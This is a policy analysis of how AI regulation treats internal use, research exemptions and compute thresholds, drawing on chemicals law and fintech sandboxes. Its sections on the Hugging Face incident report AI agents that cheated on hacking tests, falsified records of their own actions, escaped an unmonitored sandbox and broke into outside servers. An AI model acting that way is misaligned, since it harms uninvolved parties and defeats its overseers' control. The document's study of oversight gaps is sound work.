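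The California, New York and Illinois laws mention internal use directly, which avoids most of these problems. They define "deploy" as giving a third party access, so the public transparency report isn't due until release. But large frontier developers also have duties that don't depend on release. Kwon and Casper, who compared the California and New York texts, list four:

- The safety framework must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight.
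- The company must review its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".
- It must send the state confidential summaries of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months.
- When it reports a critical safety incident, it must state whether the incident involved internal use.

Neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of people using a model, the hours it runs or how far the company relies on the results, and these measures can give opposite answers. If ten engineers each run 100 copies of a model day and night, the copies do 24,000 hours of work a day. If 3,000 employees each use the model for an hour a day, it does 3,000 hours of work. Judged by headcount, the ten engineers are running a small trial, even though their copies do eight times as many hours of work.

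In practice, each developer will have to choose a measure and explain it in its framework. It must then follow what it published, which gives some protection, but the laws don't stop it from setting a high threshold.

California requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that made no new assessment in a given quarter could argue that it has nothing to summarise. It would still have to follow the framework it published.

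The duty to report incidents is also narrow. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an internal model breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone, as happened at Hugging Face, the developer might not have to report it.

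### A federal bill and China's rules

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Under the bill, developers of advanced AI would take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights (the trained parameters) on request. The bill covers anyone who develops an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". Kwon and Casper think this arguably includes a company that trains a model using 10^26 operations only to automate its own research.

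The bill would prohibit a developer that doesn't comply from deploying its system. But it defines deployment as releasing the system or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer", so the prohibition wouldn't affect a company that plans to use its model only internally. This definition fits poorly with the bill's instruction that evaluators look for "scheming behavior" and loss of control, since both can occur before release.

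China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI deliberately leave out internal use. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and Article 2 excludes companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The measures mainly regulate what the public can see and read, which has little to do with a laboratory's private coding assistant. Other Chinese laws, such as those on data security, can still apply to such an assistant.

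### Ten engineers, then everyone

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains its first model above 10^26 operations. The company has offices in San Francisco, New York and Dublin, and has not decided whether to sell the model.

- 5 January 2027: training begins.
- 2 March: ten engineers in San Francisco try the finished model on their own coding tasks.
- 1 April: 300 engineers, some of them in New York, use it every day.
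- 1 June: the whole company relies on it, including Dublin, and it writes most of the code for its successor.
- 1 September: the company starts selling access worldwide.

| Rule | Earliest plausible start | Latest plausible start | What the date depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: duties for models with systemic risk | 1 June | 1 September | Whether use in Dublin counts as placing on the market |
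| California and New York: safety framework and incident reports | 5 January | 5 January | The intention to use more than 10^26 operations |
| California and New York: review before extensive internal use | 2 March | 1 June | The meaning of "extensively" |
| New York: disclosure statement | Before 5 January | Before 1 April | Whether any of the development takes place in New York |
| California and New York: transparency report | 1 September | 1 September | Access for third parties |
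| Hawley–Blumenthal bill: handing over materials | 5 January | 1 September | Whether internal research counts as "commerce", and whether officials ask |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill: ban on deployment without compliance | 1 September | 1 September | The model leaving the developer's custody |
| China's 2023 measures | 1 September | Never | Whether the company offers the model to the public in mainland China |

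The EU's notification duty could arise before training begins, because the company knows the model will pass 10^25 operations. But the Act imposes the duty on a "provider", which Article 3(3) defines as a company that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market. A developer that hasn't decided to sell could argue that it isn't a provider yet. If it does sell in September, the earlier months aren't free of duties, because the Act also requires providers to assess risks from a model's development. If it never sells, and a court rejects the argument about Dublin, the duties for models may never apply.

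The table also doesn't show whether the ten engineers were testing the model or using it. If they had worked in Dublin, a regulator would have to decide, because EU law excludes testing before a product goes into service, which the EU's general guide to product rules defines as the first use by an end user for the intended purpose, as Pistillo notes. If the engineers gave the model old tasks with known answers and threw the results away, they were testing it. If they put its code into a product, it is hard to see why calling the work a trial should matter, and many trials include both kinds of work.

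Between March and June, the company never has to make a single, obvious decision to deploy. Engineers invite colleagues, managers approve more computing time, and people gradually stop checking every line. Mississippi's 12-month limit on xAI's turbines was open to dispute, but inspectors could at least look up a date. The word "extensively" sets no date, so two honest companies could choose days three months apart as the start of extensive use.

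### Testing Kwon and Casper's three gaps

Kwon and Casper group these problems into three gaps. The first, unclear scope, describes the EU Act well. It describes the state laws less well, since they clearly cover internal use but don't define when it becomes extensive. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has a problem with scope and also lacks an effective way to enforce the duties it would impose on internal developers. China's measures, which Kwon and Casper do not discuss, clearly exclude purely internal use.

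The second gap is that regulators assess models at fixed moments, while staff keep changing them. Engineers can train an internal model further on the company's own code, give it new tools, or make copies for different jobs, without assigning the version numbers that customers expect. If such changes improve a model by 2% a week, no single week's improvement looks important, but after a 13-week quarter the model is about 29% better.

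Kwon and Casper's criticism of the state laws is fair, because the laws let each developer decide how much a model must change before new disclosures are due. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that companies can sign to show compliance with the Act, handles the problem a little better. A signatory must reassess a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its earlier safety case. Kwon and Casper worry that a company could dismiss each small change separately, but the changes should add up, because the natural comparison is with the model as it was when the company made its safety case. The remaining weakness is that the company makes this comparison itself.

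The third gap is in the information regulators have. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem, in which regulators can't demand information until they know that the law covers a company, and can't know that without the information. This problem applies more to an unknown start-up than to OpenAI or Anthropic, which regulators already know about. A start-up with no revenue would escape the states' fuller duties even if regulators knew about it. New York's disclosure statements also help regulators identify developers. But a regulator can know about a company without knowing which models it runs internally or what they can do.

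Two of Kwon and Casper's claims about the EU are hard to reconcile. They argue that building a model into an internal system usually counts as placing it on the market. They also argue that regulators will see only a high-level framework for internal models, because the Code requires a detailed Model Report only when a company places a model on the market. If the first claim is right, most internal models should need a Model Report too. The information gap in the EU is therefore largely a result of the scope problem, and a court ruling or clearer guidance could narrow both.

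The EU has also gained powers since they wrote in January 2026. The Commission has been able since 2 August to evaluate models before release, restrict access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). OpenAI told the office about the Hugging Face break-in. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch) concludes that the Act required a report of the break-in but may not require one in future cases.

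The American states receive less information. California and New York get summaries without the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way to verify them. Illinois's yearly outside audits should help from 2028. California also protects employees who report serious risks, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report inside the company. Employee reports may be the most likely way for the state to learn of a problem with an internal model.

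A public summary can leave out uncertainty that the full report contains. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

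The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so the company was not hiding a breach. But a regulator who had only that statement would not have known how close the estimate was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

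Outsiders learned this because Anthropic agreed to give METR access. The four companies in METR's earlier pilot also took part voluntarily. METR let them withdraw silently at any point before they approved the release of their information, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor important. METR states that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

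### Why companies hold models back

Keeping a model internal can reduce a developer's legal duties, but developers also have other reasons to do it. They may need time for safety tests or lack the chips to serve millions of customers. They may also want to stop rivals from copying the model's answers, or prefer to use its computing time for their own research. Anthropic's explanation for its redactions shows that it takes the risk of helping competitors seriously.

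OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for six months, and none of the four laws in the earlier table existed at the time, so they can't explain the delay. Economists who study bunching make the same check when they look for a cluster of firms at a threshold before it came into force. Since the delay happened without the laws, a similar delay today is only weak evidence that the laws caused it.

Keeping a model internal also saves a large developer little under US state laws, because it mainly avoids the transparency report, while delaying release can be very expensive. If a model would earn $50 million a month, a two-month delay costs $100 million, a hundred times New York's maximum penalty for a first violation. In the EU, a developer could save more because it might escape all the duties for that model, but it would be relying on a disputed reading of Recital 97 and risking a large fine.

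A company has a stronger motive to keep a model internal to avoid a rule if it never planned to sell the model, because it gives up no revenue. Kwon and Casper expect companies that gain a large advantage from internal AI to arrange their activities to preserve that advantage. The prediction is reasonable, but they give no example of a company that kept a model internal to avoid a rule.

An increase in the two-month lead that METR measured would not prove that a law led companies to hold models back either, because faster research or a shortage of chips could also widen the gap between internal and public models. Stronger evidence would be a lead that grew mainly at companies covered by a new law, soon after it took effect, or an internal document in which a company gave the law as its reason for holding back a model.

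## Research, testing and "experimental" releases

A company that keeps a model in-house gives up the revenue from selling it, at least for a while. Calling the activity research, a test or a preview can cost less, because the company otherwise carries on as before.

How well a research exemption works depends mostly on who checks whether an activity is research, and which facts they check. Suppose a town requires a licence for restaurants but not for cooks who try out recipes on guests. A cook who serves the same three dishes to 40 paying strangers every Friday could call the evenings tastings. An inspector would quickly find the unlicensed restaurant by asking whether the guests pay and whether the recipes ever change, but not by accepting the cook's description.

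### Three exemptions in US chemicals law

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that wants to make a chemical new to the American market must normally notify the EPA at least 90 days beforehand so the agency can review the risks. Companies can skip or shorten this review for research, test marketing and low production volumes.

A company does not have to apply for the research exemption, according to EPA's *Research and Development Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemption for research and development* (2024), it may make the chemical only in small quantities and solely for research and development, it must warn the people who work with the chemical about any risk it has identified, and a technically qualified person must use the chemical or supervise its use. The rules set no numerical limit for "small quantities".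 Auburn University (2024), in guidance for its own laboratories, gives the definition as no more than the research reasonably needs, so a large project can justify a large batch. Product development research also qualifies, and the exemption has no time limit.

Test marketing means trying out a chemical with potential customers before the full review. Before the trial starts, the company has to fix the amount, the number of customers and the length of the trial, persuade EPA that the trial poses no unreasonable risk, and get an exemption from the agency. The federal rule reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Exemptions* (2026) sets a similar condition for significant new uses of chemicals.

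The low-volume exemption covers ordinary commercial production of up to 10,000 kilograms a year. EPA reviews these applications in 30 days.

| Exemption | Who decides that it applies | Limit on quantity | Limit on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The company | What the research reasonably needs | None |
| Test marketing | EPA | An amount and a number of customers fixed in advance | A period fixed in advance |
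| Low volume | EPA | 10,000 kilograms a year | None |

The research exemption is the easiest of these to misuse because companies decide for themselves whether it applies. But a company that claims it can't sell the chemical for ordinary use, even in tiny amounts, so the exemption doesn't help much if the company wants customers.

### PFAS and the low-volume exemption

PFAS are a large family of synthetic chemicals that resist heat, water and oil, and many of them barely break down in the environment. Some entered production through the low-volume exemption, which has a shorter review.

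Annual volume is a poor measure of the danger from a chemical that lasts. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 kilograms a year and 1%, or 100 kilograms, escapes. If half of the chemical in the environment breaks down each year, the amount there levels off at about 200 kilograms. If none breaks down, it reaches 2,000 kilograms after 20 years and keeps rising, even though the factory never exceeded its annual limit.

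In April 2021 EPA announced that new PFAS were unlikely to qualify for the exemption because their chemistry was too complex to review properly in 30 days. EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) made PFAS ineligible in December 2024. The rule also requires companies to wait for EPA's approval before they start production. Previously a company could start after 30 days if EPA had not objected, so it benefited when a review was slow.

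Exemptions that EPA had already granted were harder to undo. The agency asked companies to give up 82 exemptions for long-chain PFAS, one of the most worrying groups, and the companies withdrew more than half.

The companies applied openly and EPA allowed the chemicals, so this record isn't evidence of mislabelling. The exemption failed because it depended on how much of a chemical a company made each year, while much of the risk depended on how long the chemical lasted.

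### What the EU AI Act leaves out

Article 2(6), one of the AI Act's two research exclusions, takes a system or model out of the Act altogether if its makers developed it and put it into service solely for scientific research and development. This clearly covers a model that a university trains only to study how neural networks learn. If the university licenses the same model to a bank, research is no longer the sole purpose. A commercial developer would probably struggle to use this exclusion for a model that helps build its products, because Recital 25 deals with product-oriented research separately.

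Article 2(8) covers that kind of work. It excludes research, testing and development from the Act until the system or model goes on the market or into service, whatever the company calls the release. As with chemicals, companies do not have to apply for the exclusion. Unlike the American research exemption, it has no conditions about supervision or quantity, only a requirement that the work comply with other EU law.

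The EU AI Act's research exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which roughly means trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Under Article 60, a company that wants to try high-risk software on real people, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, must submit a plan to the national regulator, register the test, generally get the participants' informed consent and be able to reverse the system's decisions. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once, by up to six more.

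| Activity | Excluded from the Act? |
|---|---|
| A university trains a model only to study how models learn | Yes, under Article 2(6) |
| A company tests an unreleased model on its own servers | Generally yes, under Article 2(8), until release |
| A company tries an unreleased hiring tool on real applicants | No, this is real-world testing |
| A company offers an "experimental" chatbot to the public for free | No, free supply can also count as placing on the market |
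| Engineers use an unreleased model to write code for a product | Disputed, because this may count as putting a system into service |

The exclusion in Article 2(8) is hard to reconcile with the duty to notify the Commission about very large models, because that duty can arise during training. If the exclusion covered everything before release, the duty could hardly work. It makes more sense to read the exclusion as exempting ordinary development while leaving specific duties on the most capable models in place.

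### "Experimental" and "not a frontier model"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model. Within a week anyone with a free account could use it, and on 4 April Google began charging software developers for access. Google published the model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests, on 16 April, 22 days after the release.

Tulsee Doshi, a product head at Google, told TechCrunch that the company had not yet published a model card because it considered the release experimental. Doshi said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available.

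In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking commitments it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where companies promised to be open about how they assess their models' risks. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, which called on Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it. Google told Time magazine that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined its models.

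The parliamentarians had the better argument about the label. A company can reasonably want feedback before it finishes a product, but anyone with a free account faces the same risks whether or not the model is called experimental. The harm was probably small, since the card was only three weeks late. Still, this is unusually direct evidence of relabelling, because the company itself gave the label as its reason for the missing card.

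That April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card, its equivalent of Google's model card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate system card. In May, Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, argued that GPT-4.1 offered no new ways of interacting with a model and was less capable than o3, which the company had already documented.

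That is a sensible reason to do less testing, but OpenAI decided for itself what counted as a frontier model, and outsiders had no safety report they could use to check that decision.

Both companies stretched voluntary promises, but neither broke a statute, because the EU's duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025 and SB 53 did not take effect until January 2026. If SB 53 had been in force, neither label would have made much difference, because the duty to publish a transparency report depends on training compute and deployment. Google would have owed a report by 25 March if Gemini 2.5 Pro was trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI would have owed one if GPT-4.1 passed the same threshold, regardless of how that model compared with o3.

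### Previews for selected users

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding security flaws. The company gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools.

AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's definition of deployment. Under that definition, giving a single outside user access to a model is enough, unless the "primary purpose" of the access is to develop or evaluate the model. An organisation that searches its own software for flaws is using the model for its own benefit, so a preview like Anthropic's Mythos Preview very likely counts as deployment. Anthropic published a detailed system card for it anyway, so there is no sign that the company limited access to avoid disclosure.

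Other previews would be harder to classify. Suppose a developer gives a new model to 50 companies for three months and asks each for a report on what went wrong. As with the ten engineers' trial described earlier, much depends on whether the companies use the model's answers or throw them away. If they pay for access and send the answers to their own customers, it is hard to see evaluation as the primary purpose, even if they all file reports. In less clear cases a lawyer could argue either side, because the law doesn't specify whether payment, the number of users or the length of the preview should count.

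The report is due when the preview begins if the preview is a deployment, and on general release if it isn't. The developer would therefore gain only a delay, unless it never moved beyond the preview. It could then avoid the report indefinitely, but it would have to keep describing paying customers as testers.

The report is not much of a burden either. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue must publish its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, output types and intended uses, and any general restrictions. A larger developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, though it may redact trade secrets. Leading companies already publish most of this in their model cards, so they have little reason to mislabel a preview unless those assessments contain something embarrassing.

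### The test that reached Hugging Face

Exemptions for testing usually rest on the assumption that a test affects only the people running it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest example so far of a test that affected others.

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack so that it can decide which safeguards they need. On 8 July it began running a set of hacking exercises with tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work alone and without open internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises. Some exercises had accidentally been made impossible to solve.

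Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

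The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. Many had already worked out the answers by cheating, but expected the scoring program to reject answers reached that way. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scoring program didn't check how answers were reached, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused.

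The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. None of these outsiders had agreed to take part in a test.

The label "evaluation" seems to have mattered inside OpenAI as well. The company was monitoring a large majority of its internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with its public product's instructions and software. In effect, the company had exempted testing from some of its own rules, even though it was testing an especially capable model with fewer safeguards.

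Wijk and colleagues' estimates are limited because they had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the records, and because some communications were missing from their data. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the researchers say their report notes any redaction important to their conclusions.

### Which duties applied to the test

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* said that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, because the law covers only incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm and expressly excludes this kind of safety evaluation. That conclusion may well be right, but the statute is slightly less favorable to OpenAI than the article suggests.

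The legislature deliberately focused the law on actual harm. A California State Assembly committee analysis notes that amendments narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that cause such harm.

But the category for models that deceive their developer requires no injury, and its exclusion for tests covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues found that agents researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records evaluated contained small falsified passages. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the exclusion does not apply.

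The argument would still face two obstacles. The agents were trying to fool the scoring program, and it is unclear whether that program counts as a control or monitoring. The deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. That statement would help the prosecutor, but it doesn't establish a risk on that scale.

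SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and bans developers from making materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. Neither rule exempts tests, but a regulator has little to enforce if a framework includes little about how the company contains its experiments.

An earlier California bill, *SB 1047*, would have gone further, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. The bill would also have banned uses that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it exempted those exclusively for training or "reasonable evaluation". A court might not have considered it reasonable to run a hacking test without the company's usual monitors, but OpenAI could have pointed out that it had tested the isolated environment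 beforehand.

The EU's exclusion for testing before release could cover the internal research model that drove most of the attack. It would not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, if OpenAI had already put that model on the EU market. The break-in was not a planned real-world test, since OpenAI never meant the agents to leave its servers, and the exclusion has no separate provision for a laboratory test that accidentally reaches the real world.

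### California's allegations

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested its models under strict control.

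The state and OpenAI disagree about which company alerted the other. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August account, OpenAI says that its own security alert on 19 July led to an investigation that connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and that it then notified Hugging Face. In either version, Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI also accepts that it missed earlier signs in late May, when one of its teams saw agents communicating and reaching the internet.

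The complaint's most important allegation may be that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during other tests. It says OpenAI recently admitted this to the Attorney General's office but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state has yet to prove its case, and the figure could include many trivial events. If the figure is roughly right, though, most of these incidents were not public until the state used its subpoena powers. According to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026), OpenAI responded that it had improved safety since the summer.

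The complaint cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance statute, both much older than SB 53. Neither exempts research, so a company whose experiment escapes can be sued under general law even if no AI statute covers the experiment. But a nuisance case normally comes after the harm, and the court has little specific law to help it decide what precautions were adequate.

Other states had already acted. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. Alabama had joined a group of states that wrote to OpenAI earlier that month. The Iowa Attorney General's release about the group's demands called the model "experimental". The word made the accusation worse, because the states were complaining that OpenAI had run an experiment without reasonable controls. Insurance Journal's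 *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that, in the week before Alabama's announcement, OpenAI had said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research systems.

### The case for exempting research

A chemist may make 200 variants of a molecule to find one that works. If each variant needed a 90-day review, the chemist would file 200 notices, and EPA would spend most of its time on substances that nobody would sell. Some of the notices would also be nearly empty, because the chemist can't know how toxic a substance is before making enough of it to test.

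AI research has the same difficulty. A developer can't describe what a model can do until someone has tried it. Testers also have to remove some safeguards when they check for dangerous abilities, because a model that refuses to hack shows them little about what a thief could do with a stolen copy. If a law treated every test as a release, companies might run fewer tests and discover problems only after customers did. Outside testing could suffer most, because without SB 53's exception for evaluation, a developer would have to publish a report before METR's staff could start work.

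Incident reporting raises a similar worry. Wijk and colleagues say they considered, while drafting and editing their report, whether it might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators again. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures. Punishing companies that disclose accidents more heavily than those that stay silent would make it harder to learn about accidents.

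These are good reasons to exempt research from the paperwork of a product launch, but not from basic precautions. OpenAI had to turn off the filters that block hacking to measure how well its models could hack, but it could still have monitored the agents. It has since accepted this, and now requires monitoring for all evaluations in which its most capable models use tools. American chemicals law similarly exempts a laboratory from the review but still requires a qualified supervisor and a warning to staff.

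### Regulatory sandboxes

Financial regulators have tried a more controlled exemption called a regulatory sandbox, which lets a firm test a new financial product on real customers under lighter rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one of the first in 2016. Applicants have to show that their idea is new, could benefit consumers and needs a live test. The regulator then agrees limits with the firm, usually including a cap on the number of customers, a way to compensate them if something goes wrong, and an end date, typically within six months.

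The regulator accepted 50 of the 146 applications it received in the first two rounds, and 41 firms went on to test, according to its 2017 report. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox. That increase measures investors' confidence, but it gives little indication of whether customers were safer than they would have been under the ordinary rules.

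The AI Act requires EU countries to set up similar sandboxes for AI. A company agrees on a plan with the regulator and tests for a limited time, and the regulator can suspend the test if it finds a serious risk that the company can't reduce. A company that follows the plan in good faith avoids fines under the Act, but it remains liable for damage to others.

Financial start-ups in Britain gain a great deal by joining a regulatory sandbox, even with a cap and a deadline, because offering regulated financial services without permission is a crime. A frontier developer generally needs no permission to test an unreleased model on its own servers, and Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act already excludes most of this work. The developer would give up some freedom by joining a sandbox and gain very little. OpenAI therefore had no legal reason to put its July test through one, and a voluntary sandbox is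 unlikely to attract similar tests unless the law first restricts them.

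## Compute thresholds and what they count

A developer can't bring a model below a compute threshold by relabeling it. To stay below the threshold, the developer has to train less or improve the model with computation that the law doesn't count.

Developers can estimate training compute in advance, but it tracks capability only loosely. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated models' training compute from their benchmark scores and was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was trained with 10^24 operations but scored like a typical model trained with 4.6 times as many.

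### Calculating the total

Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For many models, the total training compute is approximately

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

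Suppose a company trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, or 20% more than the American states' threshold.

The formula assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters at a time, and only those count towards P. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its total would fall to 1.2 × 10^25.

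The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines also let developers calculate the total from the number of chips, their actual speed and how long they ran. Every operation counts equally regardless of its numerical precision, so a developer can't lower its total by switching to the less precise arithmetic that newer chips do faster.

An estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement. A developer could therefore honestly report 9.9 × 10^24 operations for a model that used almost 1.3 × 10^25. If its two methods gave answers on opposite sides of the EU's threshold, it would have some freedom to choose the lower one but would have to document its assumptions. SB 53's definitions, as the legal website Counsel Stack reproduces them, don't include a method or a margin of error.

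### What the rules add together

Under SB 53, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked.)

Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should generally count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which is training material written by an AI model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100.

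The guidelines also list compute that developers can leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly available;
- testing a model without improving it;
- research whose only product is what the engineers learned;
- training a larger model that the new model learns to imitate;
- training helper models, such as one that grades answers during reinforcement learning.

The table applies both sets of rules to the main ways of improving a model without raising its official total.

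| Method | SB 53 | Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing training into stages | Counted | Counted |
| Learning from a larger model | Larger model's training not mentioned | Larger model's training left out, but private data it writes counted |
| Merging models | Unclear | Training of all the merged models counted |
| Many small changes by the same developer | Counted | Counted |
| Small changes by other companies | Unclear | The other company usually takes on duties only above a third of the original compute |
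| More computation when people use the model | Not counted | Not counted |

Dividing training into stages does not reduce the compute that counts toward a threshold. If the company in the example spent 8 × 10^25 operations on its original run, 2.5 × 10^25 on further text and 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, California would still count the total of 1.2 × 10^26. The Commission treats all of a developer's work on a model from the start of the large original run as part of the same model, even after release.

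### Learning from a larger model

*Distillation* is the largest loophole in compute thresholds. Engineers train a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher" model. The student is usually more capable than if it had trained only on ordinary text with the same compute.

Suppose the trillion-parameter model teaches a 100-billion-parameter student, which trains on 10 trillion tokens. The student's own training takes 6 × 10^24 operations. The teacher needs about 2 × 10^12 operations to write each token, so the EU total depends heavily on how much of the student's training text the teacher writes.

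| Tokens written by the teacher | Compute used to write them | Student's total under the EU guidelines | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 × 10^24 | No |
| 1 trillion | 2 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 | No |
| 10 trillion | 2 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | Yes |

The guidelines therefore cover heavy distillation but not light distillation, assuming the company keeps the data private. If the company published the data, it could exclude the compute used to generate that data, but its competitors could then train on the data too.

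Even the largest total in the table is well below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. The student would exceed it only if the developer also had to count the 1.2 × 10^26 operations used to train the teacher. SB 53 doesn't mention distillation, and "the original training run" most naturally means the student's own.

A company could therefore keep the teacher in-house and sell the student without having to publish a transparency report for either. The teacher is still a frontier model, so a large developer's duties for internal use would apply to it.

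Companies have a strong commercial reason to distil, because this student would cost about a tenth as much to run as its teacher. Selling small models is therefore not evidence that a company is avoiding a compute threshold. Efficient models also aren't always distilled. Epoch AI quotes Dario Amodei saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "was not trained in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model".

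### Merging and modifying models

Engineers can sometimes combine models by averaging their parameters, which takes very little computation. The EU total for a merged model includes the computation used to train the original models. If two models each took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, the total for the merged model is 1.2 × 10^25, above the threshold of 10^25.

Under SB 53, merging two models by averaging their weights might count as a "material modification". The law adds the compute used for a modification to the model's total, but averaging takes almost none. It is unclear whether the compute used to train the second model also counts. This gap may not matter much in practice, because averaging tends to work only when the models started as copies of the same model.

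Many small changes by one developer add up under both sets of rules. Changes by different companies are harder to regulate, because the rules must specify who becomes responsible. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

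The Commission uses a fraction because the same change takes more compute on a bigger model. By the earlier formula, training on another trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 operations for a model with a trillion parameters, but only 6 × 10^22 for one with 10 billion. California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed threshold instead. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would have covered any model made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, whatever the size of the original.

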